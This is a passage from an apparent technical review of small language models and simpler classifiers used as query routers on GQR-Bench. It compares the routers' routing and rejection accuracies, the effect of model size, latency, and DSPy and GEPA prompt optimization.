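The few-shot examples still lower Qwen3.5 2B's score, but by about 15 points instead of 20. DSPy's basic prompt no longer beats GEPA's for Granite 4 Tiny. The biggest change affects a main result of the 2025 paper, that WideMLP, a fast classifier based on word counts, comes close to the best language model. WideMLP now trails Llama 3.1 8B by 7.2 points instead of 3.9, mainly because Llama did by far its worst on the small machine learning set.

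Weighting by size, however, is no more correct than the published method, since it would give HateXplain alone 44% of the weight just for being large. *Zero-Shot Learning* averages over classes for this reason, because an average over individual images rewards systems that do well on the classes with the most images. Neither average describes any particular service, whose users may send many off-topic questions and hardly any hateful posts. An operator can quickly weight the seven published rates by the service's own traffic. The choice of average barely affects in-scope accuracy, since the three supported domains have almost the same number of test queries.

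Using the same average for every router matters most in a comparison. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Šléher and colleagues give NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o-mini a rejection accuracy of 95.97%, while the 2025 paper gives 88.11%. The leaderboard figure covers only the five abusive sets, but the figures for the language-model routers in the same column are averages over all seven sets. The guardrail therefore appears to beat Llama 3.1 8B by 8 points, although the two are practically level when averaged over the same sets.

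### Telling an improvement from an exchange

When a router is changed to accept more queries, its in-scope accuracy usually rises and its rejection accuracy usually falls. Its GQR-Score may rise even if it is no better at distinguishing queries it should route from queries it should reject. If both accuracies rise on the same test, the new configuration is better on that test, however the operator weighs the two.

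This happens less often than a column of rising scores might suggest. The 2026 study compared three kinds of optimized prompt with the plain prompt on seven models, which makes 21 comparisons. Both accuracies rose in two of them and both fell in three. In the other 16, one rose and the other fell. These are the seven comparisons for few-shot prompts, with all changes in percentage points or score points:

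| Model | In-scope accuracy | Rejection accuracy | GQR-Score | Rejection points lost per in-scope point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | +2.04 | +0.29 | +1.19 | none |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | +9.98 | +5.93 | +7.44 | none |
| Mistral 7B | +18.40 | −5.27 | +9.08 | 0.29 |
| Granite 4 Tiny | +57.59 | −32.57 | +24.37 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | +2.39 | −1.63 | +0.38 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | +0.64 | −1.77 | −0.46 | 2.8 |
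| Qwen3.5 2B | +3.36 | −34.34 | −20.15 | 10.2 |

The last column shows how many points of rejection accuracy each model loses for every point of in-scope accuracy it gains. An operator can compare this ratio with how much the two accuracies matter to the service, without needing a combined score. Many services would accept Mistral 7B's loss of 0.29 points, but very few would accept Qwen3.5 2B's loss of ten.

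Even the two apparent improvements have caveats. Qwen3.5 9B made only about 40 more correct rejections out of 13,457, in a single run, so it is safer to say that its routing improved and its rejection did not visibly worsen. For Qwen3.5 0.8B, the average combines gains and losses on different datasets. Its rejection rate rose from 59% to 92% on HateXplain, but fell from 55% to 37% on the Slovak posts and from 45% to 11% on the machine-learning questions. The new prompt might well be worse for a service with Slovak users.

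Changing a threshold always trades in-scope accuracy against rejection accuracy. When Šléher and colleagues raised WideMLP's threshold from 0.75 to 0.99, in-scope accuracy fell from 93.67% to 84.49% and rejection accuracy rose from 73.33% to 91.25%. The GQR-Score rose by 5.5 points, although the model itself had not changed.

Prompt changes are harder to classify. Granite 4 Tiny lost a third of its rejection accuracy with few-shot examples, but it may still have become better at separating in-scope queries from those it should reject. A rough check is to compare it with a random mix of two existing routers, which requires no new skill. ModernBERT, one of the fine-tuned classifiers in the 2025 study, has 99.94% in-scope accuracy and 19.74% rejection accuracy. If an operator sent a random 92% of queries to ModernBERT and the rest to Granite with its plain prompt, the mix would match few-shot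 Granite's in-scope accuracy of 94.88% but reject only about 26% of the queries it should, compared with 67% for few-shot Granite. The examples therefore did much more than make Granite accept queries indiscriminately.

A more exact check needs a confidence score for each query. The Open Set Classification Rate curve, which *OpenAUC* builds on, uses these scores to plot the share of in-scope queries that a system accepts and classifies correctly against the share of out-of-scope queries that it wrongly accepts, at every threshold. An operator can plot this curve for the old and new prompts and compare how many queries each routes correctly at the same rejection accuracy. If one curve is higher throughout, that prompt is better at every level of rejection accuracy.

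*OpenAUC* proposes the area under this curve as a single score. It equals the probability that the classifier picks the right class for a random in-scope query and the system gives a random out-of-scope query a higher rejection score than the in-scope one. The argument for it is that the best threshold depends on how many out-of-scope queries arrive, which nobody knows during training. The score is therefore good for developing detectors, but weaker for choosing a router to deploy, because it also counts thresholds that no operator would use. A language model that returns only a label has one operating point for each prompt, so it has no curve to measure.

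### What a single score hides

Two routers can have nearly the same score for opposite reasons. ModernBERT has a GQR-Score of 33.0 because it accepts almost every query, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 30.7 in the 2026 study because it accepts almost none. Their balanced accuracies are even closer, at 59.8 and 59.0. Both GQR-Bench papers publish routing accuracy and rejection accuracy next to the score, so readers can tell the two cases apart.

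In-scope accuracy is also ambiguous, because it counts misroutes and false rejections as the same error. A router with 90% in-scope accuracy might wrongly reject 100 of every 1,000 in-scope queries, or send 100 of them to the wrong specialist. In the first case, the router probably needs to be less cautious. In the second, adjusting its caution would help little, and the operator may need to describe the boundary between law and finance more clearly.

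Systems with nearly the same rejection accuracy can also fail on very different queries. In the 2025 study, NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o-mini had a rejection accuracy of 88.11%, and Llama 3.1 8B as a router had 88.00%. But NeMo let through 43% of Web Questions and 20% of the machine-learning questions, while Llama let through 9% of Web Questions and 54% of the machine-learning questions.

The effect of format failures on the score depends on how the software handles unreadable answers. Suppose a model recognizes every query correctly but, for 30% of them, writes a sentence instead of one of the allowed labels. If the software treats an unreadable answer as a rejection, the model gets 70% in-scope accuracy, 100% rejection accuracy and a GQR-Score of 82.4. If the software counts unreadable answers as errors, both accuracies and the score are 70%. The choice of rule changes the score by about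 12 points, and the more generous rule makes formatting failures look like cautious rejections.

Šléher and colleagues recognize a related problem in their own results. Their score does not distinguish between a model that lacks domain knowledge, one that has the knowledge but fails to follow the format, and one that refuses as a matter of policy. They say this makes it difficult to choose between retraining the model, repairing the prompt and redesigning the labels.

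A confusion matrix, which is a table of counts, solves most of these problems. For the law, finance and healthcare service, it would have a row for each supported domain and each type of query to reject, and a column for each possible answer: law, finance, healthcare, reject and unreadable. Misroutes, false rejections, false acceptances and format failures are then counted in separate cells, and readers can use the counts to calculate either mean with either kind of average. The operator still has to supply the mix of queries the service receives, because a test set with 40% in-scope queries doesn't show whether real traffic will be 40% or 95% in-scope.

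## Choosing a model: size, family and simpler classifiers

Šléher and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open-weight models the same short prompt and the same GQR-Bench queries. Four of the models have 20 billion parameters or more, too many to count as small, but including them shows what an operator gives up by choosing a smaller model. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always produces its most probable next token, and kept each model's default quantization, which rounds the parameters to save memory. They ran each model once, on a machine with two RTX 4090 graphics cards.

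| Family | Parameters | In-scope accuracy | Rejection accuracy | GQR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M | 50.28 | 4.52 | 8.30 |
| | 1B | 65.43 | 31.17 | 42.22 |
| | 4B | 85.04 | 98.10 | 91.11 |
| | 12B | 94.56 | 96.60 | 95.57 |
| | 27B | 94.69 | 97.37 | 96.01 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5B | 92.63 | 95.01 | 93.81 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 76.99 | 96.62 | 85.70 |
| | 8B | 84.46 | 98.40 | 90.89 |
| | 14B | 93.19 | 95.87 | 94.51 |
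| | 30B | 94.33 | 96.12 | 95.22 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 79.73 | 48.55 | 60.35 |
| | 2B | 90.42 | 90.74 | 90.58 |
| | 4B | 88.80 | 97.55 | 92.97 |
| | 9B | 92.48 | 96.71 | 94.55 |
| Granite 3.3 | 2B | 54.42 | 99.33 | 70.32 |
| | 8B | 75.54 | 98.38 | 85.46 |
| Granite 4 Tiny | 7B | 37.29 | 99.75 | 54.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 18.11 | 99.97 | 30.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 96.04 | 95.27 | 95.65 |
| Mistral | 7B | 69.53 | 99.29 | 81.79 |
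| Phi-4 | 14B | 96.03 | 90.98 | 93.44 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 94.99 | 94.91 | 94.95 |

### What more parameters buy

Larger models within a family score higher, but the gains shrink quickly. Gemma 3 gains 49 points from 1B to 4B, 4.5 points from 4B to 12B and less than half a point from 12B to 27B. Qwen3.5 gains 30 points from 0.8B to 2B, then 2.4 and 1.6 points at the next two sizes.

The small later gains can still matter to users. Gemma 3 4B fails to route 150 of every 1,000 in-scope queries correctly, and the 12B version fails on 54. Moving from Qwen3.5 2B to 4B slightly lowers in-scope accuracy, but the share of general-knowledge questions that get through falls from 16% to 6%, and the share of machine-learning questions from 23% to zero. For a service that mostly has to turn away harmless off-topic questions, the improvement would be larger than 2.4 points.

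The seven models with at least 12 billion parameters all score between 93.4 and 96.0. Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B score within half a point of one another, and sampling error alone is about ±0.3 points on each score. This evidence does not justify paying for a 70-billion-parameter model to screen queries.

But the top models' similar scores may be due as much to the benchmark as to the models. Šléher and colleagues suggest that GQR-Bench saturates once a model is capable enough, which is plausible for a test with three very different domains and mostly far-scope queries to reject. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 models of 135 million to 9 billion parameters on eight sets of user requests, with no examples in the prompt. On SNIPS, which has only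 seven intents, 32 of the models got over 80% right, including some that did very badly on other sets. On six of the other sets, with 20 to 117 intents each, no model reached 80%. An operator with dozens of specialists shouldn't expect scores as high as those in the table above.

### From accepting everything to refusing too much

The typical error changes as models grow. Gemma 3 270M rejects under 5% of the queries it should reject and correctly routes only half of the in-scope ones, where random guessing among the three domains would get a third. Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3.5 0.8B also fail to reject more than half of the queries they should, possibly because rejecting a query requires comparing it with all three domains and finding that none fits, which is harder than naming the nearest one.

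Mid-sized models usually reject too many queries. Of the eleven models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, eight route fewer than 86% of in-scope queries correctly while rejecting more than 96% of the queries they should reject. Llama 3.2 3B is the most extreme case. The three exceptions are Qwen3.5 2B, Qwen3.5 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, all recent releases.

As Gemma 3 gets larger, it improves first at rejection and then at routing. Its rejection accuracy rises from 31% at 1B to 98% at 4B. Between 4B and 12B, rejection accuracy falls slightly and in-scope accuracy rises by almost ten points. The smallest Qwen3 model tested, at 4B, already rejects queries readily, and nearly all the improvement in the larger Qwen3 models is in routing.

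The two kinds of failure call for different responses. Šléher and colleagues argue that the overcautious models mostly have the subject knowledge but fail to choose one of the allowed labels. This fits the large routing gains that Mistral 7B and Granite 4 Tiny made with few-shot prompts. Prompt changes helped Qwen3.5 0.8B less, and its best score was still below 68. A low score in the table therefore reflects one prompt as well as the model, and it is a better reason to drop a 1-billion-parameter model than a 7-billion-parameter one.

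### Comparing families

Across families, size predicts GQR-Score poorly. Qwen3.5 2B scores 90.58, almost the same as Qwen3 8B and 60 points more than the slightly larger Llama 3.2 3B. It also scores 20 points more than Granite 3.3 2B, which has the same nominal size. Among the twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between size and GQR-Score is only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that larger models always scored higher and 0 would mean no relationship.

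Ganesh and colleagues also found size an unreliable guide to performance. In their tests, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 63.2% and beat every 7-billion-parameter base model (one trained only to continue text). Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the average by 1.2 to 9.5 points in all six models they could compare with and without it. Very small models still did badly, with only one under 3 billion parameters averaging above 50%.

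A newer release often improves accuracy, but not always. Qwen3.5 4B is the same size as Qwen3 4B, but its in-scope accuracy is almost 12 points higher and its rejection accuracy is one point higher. Under this prompt, however, the newer Granite 4 Tiny routes half as many in-scope queries correctly as Granite 3.3 8B.

Rankings from ordinary classification tests don't carry over well either, because those tests usually have no reject option. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 was the best model that Ganesh and colleagues tested. On GQR-Bench, Mistral 7B fails on 305 of every 1,000 in-scope queries, more than Gemma 3 4B, which is about half its size. The studies may have used different versions and prompts, but the most likely explanation is the rejection label. A model that chooses well among topics can still answer "none of these" far too often, and a test without that label can't detect this error.

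Ganesh and colleagues also found that typing errors in a set of voice-assistant requests lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 11.7 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had been the most accurate model on clean text. They generated the errors only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but misspelled queries are easy to add to a test set. They also limited each model's output to 20 tokens. One small reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, used all 20 before naming a label and scored zero. A gatekeeper needs either a model that answers directly or enough tokens and time for the reasoning.

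### Classifiers that don't generate text

A gatekeeper doesn't have to be a generative model. In their 2025 study, Šléher and colleagues compared prompted language models with several older or simpler methods:

- **fastText** represents a query through vectors for its words and for fragments of words, so it can cope with words it hasn't seen. One yes-or-no classifier per domain works from these vectors, and the router rejects the query if all three answer no.
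- **WideMLP** looks at which words a query contains, ignores their order and gives rare words more weight. A neural network with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units turns this into a score for each domain. The router rejects the query if no score reaches a threshold, here 0.99.
- **Embeddings with a support vector machine** combine two tools. A small pretrained model, bge-small, turns the query into a vector that reflects its meaning, and a support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around each domain.
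- **Semantic Router**, an open-source library, compares the query's vector with those of a few example queries for each destination and rejects it if nothing is similar enough.
- **Fine-tuned BERT models** are pretrained text encoders, which read text but don't generate it. The researchers trained all of their parameters further on the routing task and used the same 0.99 threshold as for WideMLP.

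| Method | In-scope accuracy | Rejection accuracy | GQR-Score | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideMLP | 84.49 | 91.25 | 87.74 | 3.59 |
| Embeddings + SVM | 99.42 | 71.15 | 82.94 | 1.52 |
| fastText | 95.80 | 68.85 | 80.12 | 0.09 |
| Semantic Router | 90.00 | 42.45 | 57.69 | 35.5 |
| Multilingual BERT | 99.90 | 19.80 | 33.05 | 3.47 |
| ModernBERT | 99.94 | 19.74 | 32.97 | 8.79 |
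| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 95.66 | 88.00 | 91.67 | 62.8 |

WideMLP beats nine of the 22 language models under the plain prompt. Of the six models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, only Qwen3.5 2B scores higher than WideMLP, and the other five score below fastText. Someone considering a 1-billion-parameter language model because it is cheap should probably train a classifier instead.

WideMLP makes more errors than a good small language model. Per 1,000 queries of each kind, it fails to route 155 in-scope queries correctly and accepts 87 that it should reject. The figures for Gemma 4 E2B are 74 and 50, roughly half as many. Gemma 4 E2B also had no training on the three domains, while WideMLP was trained on labeled queries from the same sources as the in-scope test.

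Semantic Router's low score comes mainly from abusive text. It rejected 97% of the general-knowledge questions but only 20% to 40% of the posts in the five abusive sets. Šléher and colleagues attribute its poor rejection to a lack of training examples of queries to reject, but none of the other methods had such examples either. An operator whose off-topic traffic consists of harmless questions might get much better results than its score of 57.69. At 35 milliseconds, though, it is slow for a method meant to avoid running a language model.

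### Why the BERT models accepted almost everything

Šléher and colleagues report the BERT models' failure to reject without explaining it, but the training procedure suggests a cause.

Each domain has its own output $z$, which the model converts into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0.99 corresponds to $z = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$. The training penalty for a law query includes $-\ln \sigma(z_{\text{law}})$, which keeps shrinking as $z_{\text{law}}$ grows, so training continues to push the output up well after the model classifies the query correctly. With three easily separated sources and a powerful model, nearly all outputs end up far above 4.6. The test results confirm this for familiar text, since 99.9% in-scope accuracy means that almost every in-scope query reached 0.99.

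The training does nothing to lower the outputs for text outside the three domains. Every training query belongs to one of those domains, so the law output only has to distinguish law from finance and healthcare. A rule as crude as "neither about money nor about illness" would be enough, and a hateful post also fits that rule. Shu and colleagues introduced separate yes-or-no outputs so that a classifier could reject queries. These outputs allow all three scores to be low but don't ensure that they are.

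Earlier research found the same weakness. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), a fine-tuned BERT model classified newsgroup posts more accurately than an older neural network, 87.4% against 83.9%. But the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was larger, at 9.5 percentage points against 4.0, and it was also overconfident on out-of-distribution text. Changing how encoders are fine-tuned can reduce this weakness. *NoiER* (2021), which calls the failure to separate familiar from unfamiliar text "distribution collapse", reports that adding noise entropy regularisation to fine-tuning greatly improved detection without much loss in classification performance.

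WideMLP had the same kind of outputs and the same threshold, yet it rejected 91%, plausibly because it fits the training data less completely. About 15% of in-scope queries score below 0.99, so the threshold falls within the range where WideMLP's scores vary. The BERT models' scores are typically so high that a threshold of 0.99 filters out almost nothing. A much stricter threshold might have helped them, but the study reports results only for 0.99.

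The SVM matched the BERT models' in-scope accuracy to within about half a point and still rejected 71% of the other queries. It used vectors from a frozen encoder, and its score depends on how similar a query is to the training examples, so text unlike any of them gets a weak score for every domain. This may explain the rejections, but the encoder, the classifier and the rejection rule all differ from those of the BERT models, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference.

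A fine-tuned encoder may reject fewer out-of-scope queries than a prompted model, even when its training data includes out-of-scope examples. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared the two approaches on CLINC150. RoBERTa had 96.0% in-scope accuracy and caught 58.1% of the out-of-scope queries, almost exactly what Larson and colleagues got from BERT in 2019. With no training examples, Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model, had 89.2% in-scope accuracy and caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries. Many operators would accept losing 7 points of in-scope accuracy to gain 27 points of rejection accuracy. But Claude Haiku isn't one of the small open-weight models covered here, so the result is stronger evidence for prompting in general than for any 4-billion-parameter model.

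Rodrigues and Vas also tested what happens when the destinations change. They trained RoBERTa on 75 of the intents and tested it on queries for the other 75. It scored zero because it had no outputs for the new intents. Claude Haiku got about 94% on both halves once its prompt listed the right labels. An operator who adds a specialist every month would have to collect labels and retrain a classifier each time. RoBERTa did better on ATIS, a narrow and stable set of flight enquiries with plenty of labeled data, where it got 95.9% and Claude Haiku got 84.1%.

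Some developers train a small language model specifically for routing. Tran, Paracha and Hafeez (2025), in *Arch-Router*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to match queries with domains and actions that the operator describes, so the operator can add destinations without retraining the model. Others split the work among several encoders. The router in *98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU* (2026) runs three fine-tuned copies of a ModernBERT variant at the same time, one to classify the domain, one to detect attempts to bypass safety rules and one to detect personal data. The GQR-Bench comparison includes neither design, so anyone considering either should first measure its rejection accuracy on their own queries.

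### How much time the simpler methods save

Šléher and colleagues (2026) write that fastText and WideMLP are 100 to 1,000 times faster than the small language models they timed. With the plain prompt, those models took from 20 milliseconds (Gemma 4 E2B) to 50 milliseconds (Qwen3.5 9B). The claim holds for fastText, which is about 220 to 560 times faster, but WideMLP is only about 6 to 14 times faster.

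The same exaggeration appears in the 2025 paper, which describes WideMLP as two orders of magnitude faster than Llama 3.1 8B, although the measured ratio is about 17. A factor of more than 100 holds only against GPT-4o-mini, which ran remotely. On the benchmark's website, Šléher and colleagues also say WideMLP takes less than a millisecond, but in the paper it never took less than 2.4 milliseconds per query, even in batches. The SVM on embeddings took less than half as long as WideMLP, so WideMLP isn't the obvious choice for speed.

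Replacing WideMLP with Gemma 4 E2B adds 16 milliseconds, which a user who waits a second or more for the specialist's answer will hardly notice. The number of queries each machine can handle can matter more. With 32 queries at a time, Llama 3.1 8B took about 20 milliseconds per query, so it handled roughly 50 queries a second, while fastText could handle more than 12,000.

Latency varies widely with hardware and output format. Ganesh and colleagues report 20.8 milliseconds per query for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a V100 graphics card, calculated from total throughput. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (Johnson and Lee, 2026) reports a median of 988 milliseconds for a model of the same name and size, almost 50 times as long. That test used a cheaper T4 card and required structured output with a confidence value, which takes longer to generate than a bare label. On the same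 type of card, *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders handled 95% of 200-token queries within 7 milliseconds (DistilBERT) to 24 milliseconds (DeBERTa-v3). The latency gap between encoders and language models can therefore be much wider on modest hardware than on the machine used for GQR-Bench.

Without a graphics card, even very small language models are slow. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) tested models on ordinary processors, and none took less than 100 milliseconds per item. The most efficient of the accurate models, which had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, took 243 to 312 milliseconds. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters took 2.8 seconds.

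Johnson and Lee also set a standard before their main experiment: at least 85% accuracy, with 95% of queries finished within two seconds. No model met both requirements. The best small model, Qwen2.5-3B, reached 79.3% accuracy on six labels, with no option to reject a query. Some of the labels separate simple coding tasks from complex ones, which is harder than telling law from healthcare. With only 60 distinct test cases, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model could have reached 85% on a larger test. The experiment gives better evidence of the problems caused by slow hardware and vague categories than of the limits of small models.

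### A rule for choosing

An operator should choose the fastest model that meets a minimum for each accuracy on the service's own queries. In practice:

1. Set the two minimums before comparing models, according to how much harm a false rejection and a false acceptance would do.

2. If the destinations are stable and there are labeled queries for each, train a simple classifier first, such as an SVM on embeddings or WideMLP. If it meets both minimums, including on near-scope queries, a language model may not be worth its cost. If it doesn't, it still gives a baseline that any language model should beat.

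3. Otherwise, start with recent instruction-tuned models of about 4 to 5 billion parameters from at least two families. Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5 4B are reasonable candidates on present evidence. Models under 2 billion parameters are rarely worth testing as prompted gatekeepers.

4. If none of them passes, look at how they fail. An overcautious model deserves another prompt. If a model accepts too much, or a new prompt doesn't help, try one with 9 to 14 billion parameters.

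5. Time the finalists on the hardware that will run them, with the full prompt and at the expected load.

Suppose an operator requires at least 90% in-scope accuracy and 95% rejection accuracy. On GQR-Bench, four models of up to 14 billion parameters meet both minimums under the plain prompt: Gemma 4 E2B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. Gemma 4 E2B would be the natural choice because it takes only 20 milliseconds, but its rejection accuracy of 95.01% is too close to the minimum to rely on. Qwen3.5 9B is safer if the operator can't tolerate a result slightly below 95%, since its rejection accuracy is 96.71%, though it takes 50 milliseconds.

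## Writing the prompt that asks for a route or a rejection

All 22 models in the previous comparison used the same prompt, which suited some of them poorly. When Šléher and colleagues gave Granite 4 Tiny a different prompt in the 2026 study, its in-scope accuracy rose from 37.29% to 90.90%, but its rejection accuracy fell from 99.75% to 76.45%. Rewording a prompt can stop a router from rejecting too many valid queries, but it can also cause the router to accept queries it used to reject.

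### What the published prompts contain

Šléher and colleagues wrote the 2025 routing prompt by hand. The 2026 study includes a version for DSPy, a prompt-building toolkit, with almost the same wording. Both prompts begin by calling the model a highly accurate text classifier. They then list the allowed labels, give a rule for doubtful queries and instruct the model to answer with only the label.

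The labels are Law, Finance, Health and Other in the 2025 prompt, and law, finance, healthcare and ood in the DSPy version. Neither prompt describes what a domain covers, so the model has no guidance on whether inheritance tax is law or finance. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document collection, compares a prompt with only the names of the sixteen categories, one with definitions fitted to the collection and one with dictionary definitions. This separates the effect of naming a category from the effect of describing what the annotators put in it. An operator who has settled the borderline cases for a test set can copy those decisions into the prompt.

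A query that doesn't "clearly" belong to one of the domains "MUST be categorized as ood". This rule works like a rejection threshold written in words. A cautious model could decide that the tenant's question about a withheld deposit doesn't clearly belong to law and reject it. The DSPy version repeats the rule in its description of the answer. Neither prompt includes anything to balance the rule, such as a reminder that rejecting a question about law is also a mistake.

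The model is told to give only the label because software has to read the answer. The 2025 prompt also ends with "Category:", so a label is the natural next word.

The name of the reject label may matter too. "Other" is an ordinary word, while "ood" is a research abbreviation that the prompt doesn't explain. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) reports that training a compact classifier on several wordings of each label helped it handle unfamiliar ordinary words, but not abbreviations or internal codes. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested few-shot prompts for detecting illicit promotion, and meaningful labels consistently beat abstract ones when there were more than two classes. These results favor a label such as "none of these". But the abbreviation is probably not the main cause of over-rejection, because Llama 3.2 3B refused most in-scope queries in the 2025 study,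 which used the label "Other".

A catch-all category can be hard for a model to identify even when its label is an ordinary word. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) had language models sort Reddit responses to misinformation into belief, fact-checking and other. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached F-measures of 0.44 to 0.73 on belief, depending on the topic, but only 0.23 to 0.37 on "other". A router's prompt can make its reject label more specific by naming a few near-scope subjects that belong there, such as pets or choosing a law school.

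### Four ways to arrive at a prompt

The 2026 study tried four strategies on seven of its models, without changing any model's parameters.

The **fixed prompt** is a hand-written template, the same for every model. The 22-model comparison used it.

In DSPy, a **signature** describes a task. The developer declares the input (a query), the output (a route that must be one of four values) and the instructions, and DSPy arranges them in its own prompt layout. The prompt contains no examples.

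The **few-shot search** adds examples to the signature. The researchers gave it 30 training queries and allowed up to six examples per prompt. It works as follows:

1. The model labels the training queries, and the search keeps those it gets right as possible examples.
2. The search assembles several prompts with different sets of examples.
3. It scores each prompt on a set of validation queries and returns the best one.

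The researchers set the number of candidate prompts to four instead of the default 16. According to DSPy's guide to these methods, *BootstrapFewShot family*, the search also includes three standard candidates: one with no examples, one with only labelled examples and one built from the training queries in their original order. DSPy's source code adds these three to the number requested, so the study's setting would produce seven prompts.

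For a task that involves reasoning, the examples can include the reasoning that led to a correct answer. Here they contain only a query and its label, so an example chosen because the model answered it correctly differs from any other labelled query only in that the model could already handle it. Such examples show what an answer should look like but help little with difficult queries.

**GEPA** changes the instructions. It gives a larger model, here GPT-5.4, the current prompt's results on some training queries, and the model writes a new version. GEPA tests each new version and builds on those that do well. The researchers started GEPA from the few-shot prompt and gave it 100 training and 30 validation queries, using its "light" preset.

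### What happened to both accuracies

Each cell gives in-scope accuracy, then rejection accuracy:

| Model | Fixed prompt | Signature | Few-shot search | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.48 / 96.71 | 94.84 / 92.31 | 94.52 / 97.00 | 94.81 / 96.36 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 92.63 / 95.01 | 94.72 / 85.19 | 95.02 / 93.38 | 94.71 / 85.52 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.80 / 97.55 | 89.44 / 95.78 | 89.44 / 95.78 | 87.08 / 96.88 |
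| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.42 / 90.74 | 79.06 / 82.29 | 93.78 / 56.40 | 93.52 / 72.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.53 / 99.29 | 67.18 / 92.94 | 87.93 / 94.02 | 92.37 / 75.26 |
| Granite 4 Tiny | 37.29 / 99.75 | 90.90 / 76.45 | 94.88 / 67.18 | 95.09 / 71.43 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 79.73 / 48.55 | 11.22 / 99.56 | 89.71 / 54.48 | 32.49 / 98.98 |

The few-shot search gave the best GQR-Score for four models (Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 E2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 0.8B). The signature was best for Granite, and the fixed prompt was best for Qwen3.5 4B and 2B.

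Granite improved most. With the signature, it correctly routed 909 of every 1,000 in-scope queries, up from 373. But it also let through 405 of every 1,000 general-knowledge questions, up from 15, and more than half of the machine-learning questions, up from none. It still rejected about 92% of the posts in Jigsaw and HateXplain. Adding examples raised in-scope accuracy by another four points but lowered rejection accuracy by nine. With those examples, Granite accepted 46% of the Slovak hate-speech posts.

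The signature alone lowered Mistral 7B's routing and rejection accuracy, so the large gain in routing accuracy under the few-shot prompt came from the examples. GEPA then raised routing accuracy by another four points but lowered rejection accuracy by almost 19.

Qwen3.5 2B already scored about 90% on both measures with its fixed prompt, and every other prompt lowered its rejection accuracy by at least eight points. For Qwen3.5 0.8B, the prompt seems to matter more than the query. Changing only the prompt took it from accepting half of the queries it should have rejected to rejecting almost everything, then back again.

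The operator in the earlier example required 90% in-scope accuracy and 95% rejection accuracy, which Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E2B reached with the fixed prompt. Prompt optimization turned very bad routers into mediocre ones, but none of the three optimized prompts brought another model up to both minimums, and all three lowered Gemma's rejection accuracy below 95%.

None of the seven models got its best score with GEPA. Šléher and colleagues suggest that a good few-shot prompt leaves little for a rewrite to improve, so small edits either do nothing or upset the balance. This is plausible for Qwen3.5 9B, where the two prompts score within 0.2 points of each other. It doesn't fit Qwen3.5 2B, which scored poorly with the few-shot prompt and improved from 70.43 to 81.61 with GEPA. They name Granite as the only model for which GEPA beat the few-shot prompt, but their figures show that it did so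 for Qwen3.5 2B too. The trial was also small, with one run per model and the lightest preset, so it is weak evidence of what GEPA could do with more data.

### Why the search may have missed lost rejections

If the 30 queries for the few-shot search came from GQR-Bench's training data, which has no queries to reject, every example in the resulting prompts showed an accepted query. Worse, the search would not have detected when a prompt stopped rejecting queries. Šléher and colleagues don't report the labels of the 30 queries, but the results give some indication of them.

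The prompt without examples is always one of the candidates, so the table shows what the search preferred to it. For Qwen3.5 2B, the search chose 93.78% in-scope accuracy and 56.40% rejection accuracy over 79.06% and 82.29%. Let $r$ be the share of validation queries that the router should reject. If the candidates behaved as they did in the full test, the few-shot prompt would win only when

$$14.72\,(1-r) > 25.89\,r, \quad \text{or} \quad r < 0.36$$

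For Granite the same calculation gives $r < 0.30$, so the search probably used few queries that should be rejected, or none. GEPA's result for Qwen3.5 0.8B is evidence against this, because a search scored only on in-scope queries should not have replaced a prompt that routed 89.71% of them correctly with one that routed 32.49%. Either GEPA's validation queries had a different mix, or the prompt performed differently in the full test.

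Chance may explain some of this. If a prompt's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 30 queries has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too wide to rank seven similar prompts.

It may also explain why the signature and few-shot results for Qwen3.5 4B are identical in the table and match to two decimal places on all seven reject sets. In DSPy's code, the search tries the prompt without examples first and replaces it only if another scores strictly higher. Ties are likely with so few validation queries, and if the prompt without examples ties for the top score, the search keeps it. The "few-shot" prompt for this model was therefore probably the bare signature, though a copying error in the paper would produce the same match. In either case, the row is not evidence of how examples affect Qwen3.5 4B.

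### Unreadable answers or too many rejections?

Šléher and colleagues attribute the overcautious models' low in-scope accuracy to format failures, and say that examples help by showing what a valid answer looks like. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the same models default to the rejection label. That is a different fault, because a model that answers "ood" to the tenant's question has followed the format but made the wrong decision.

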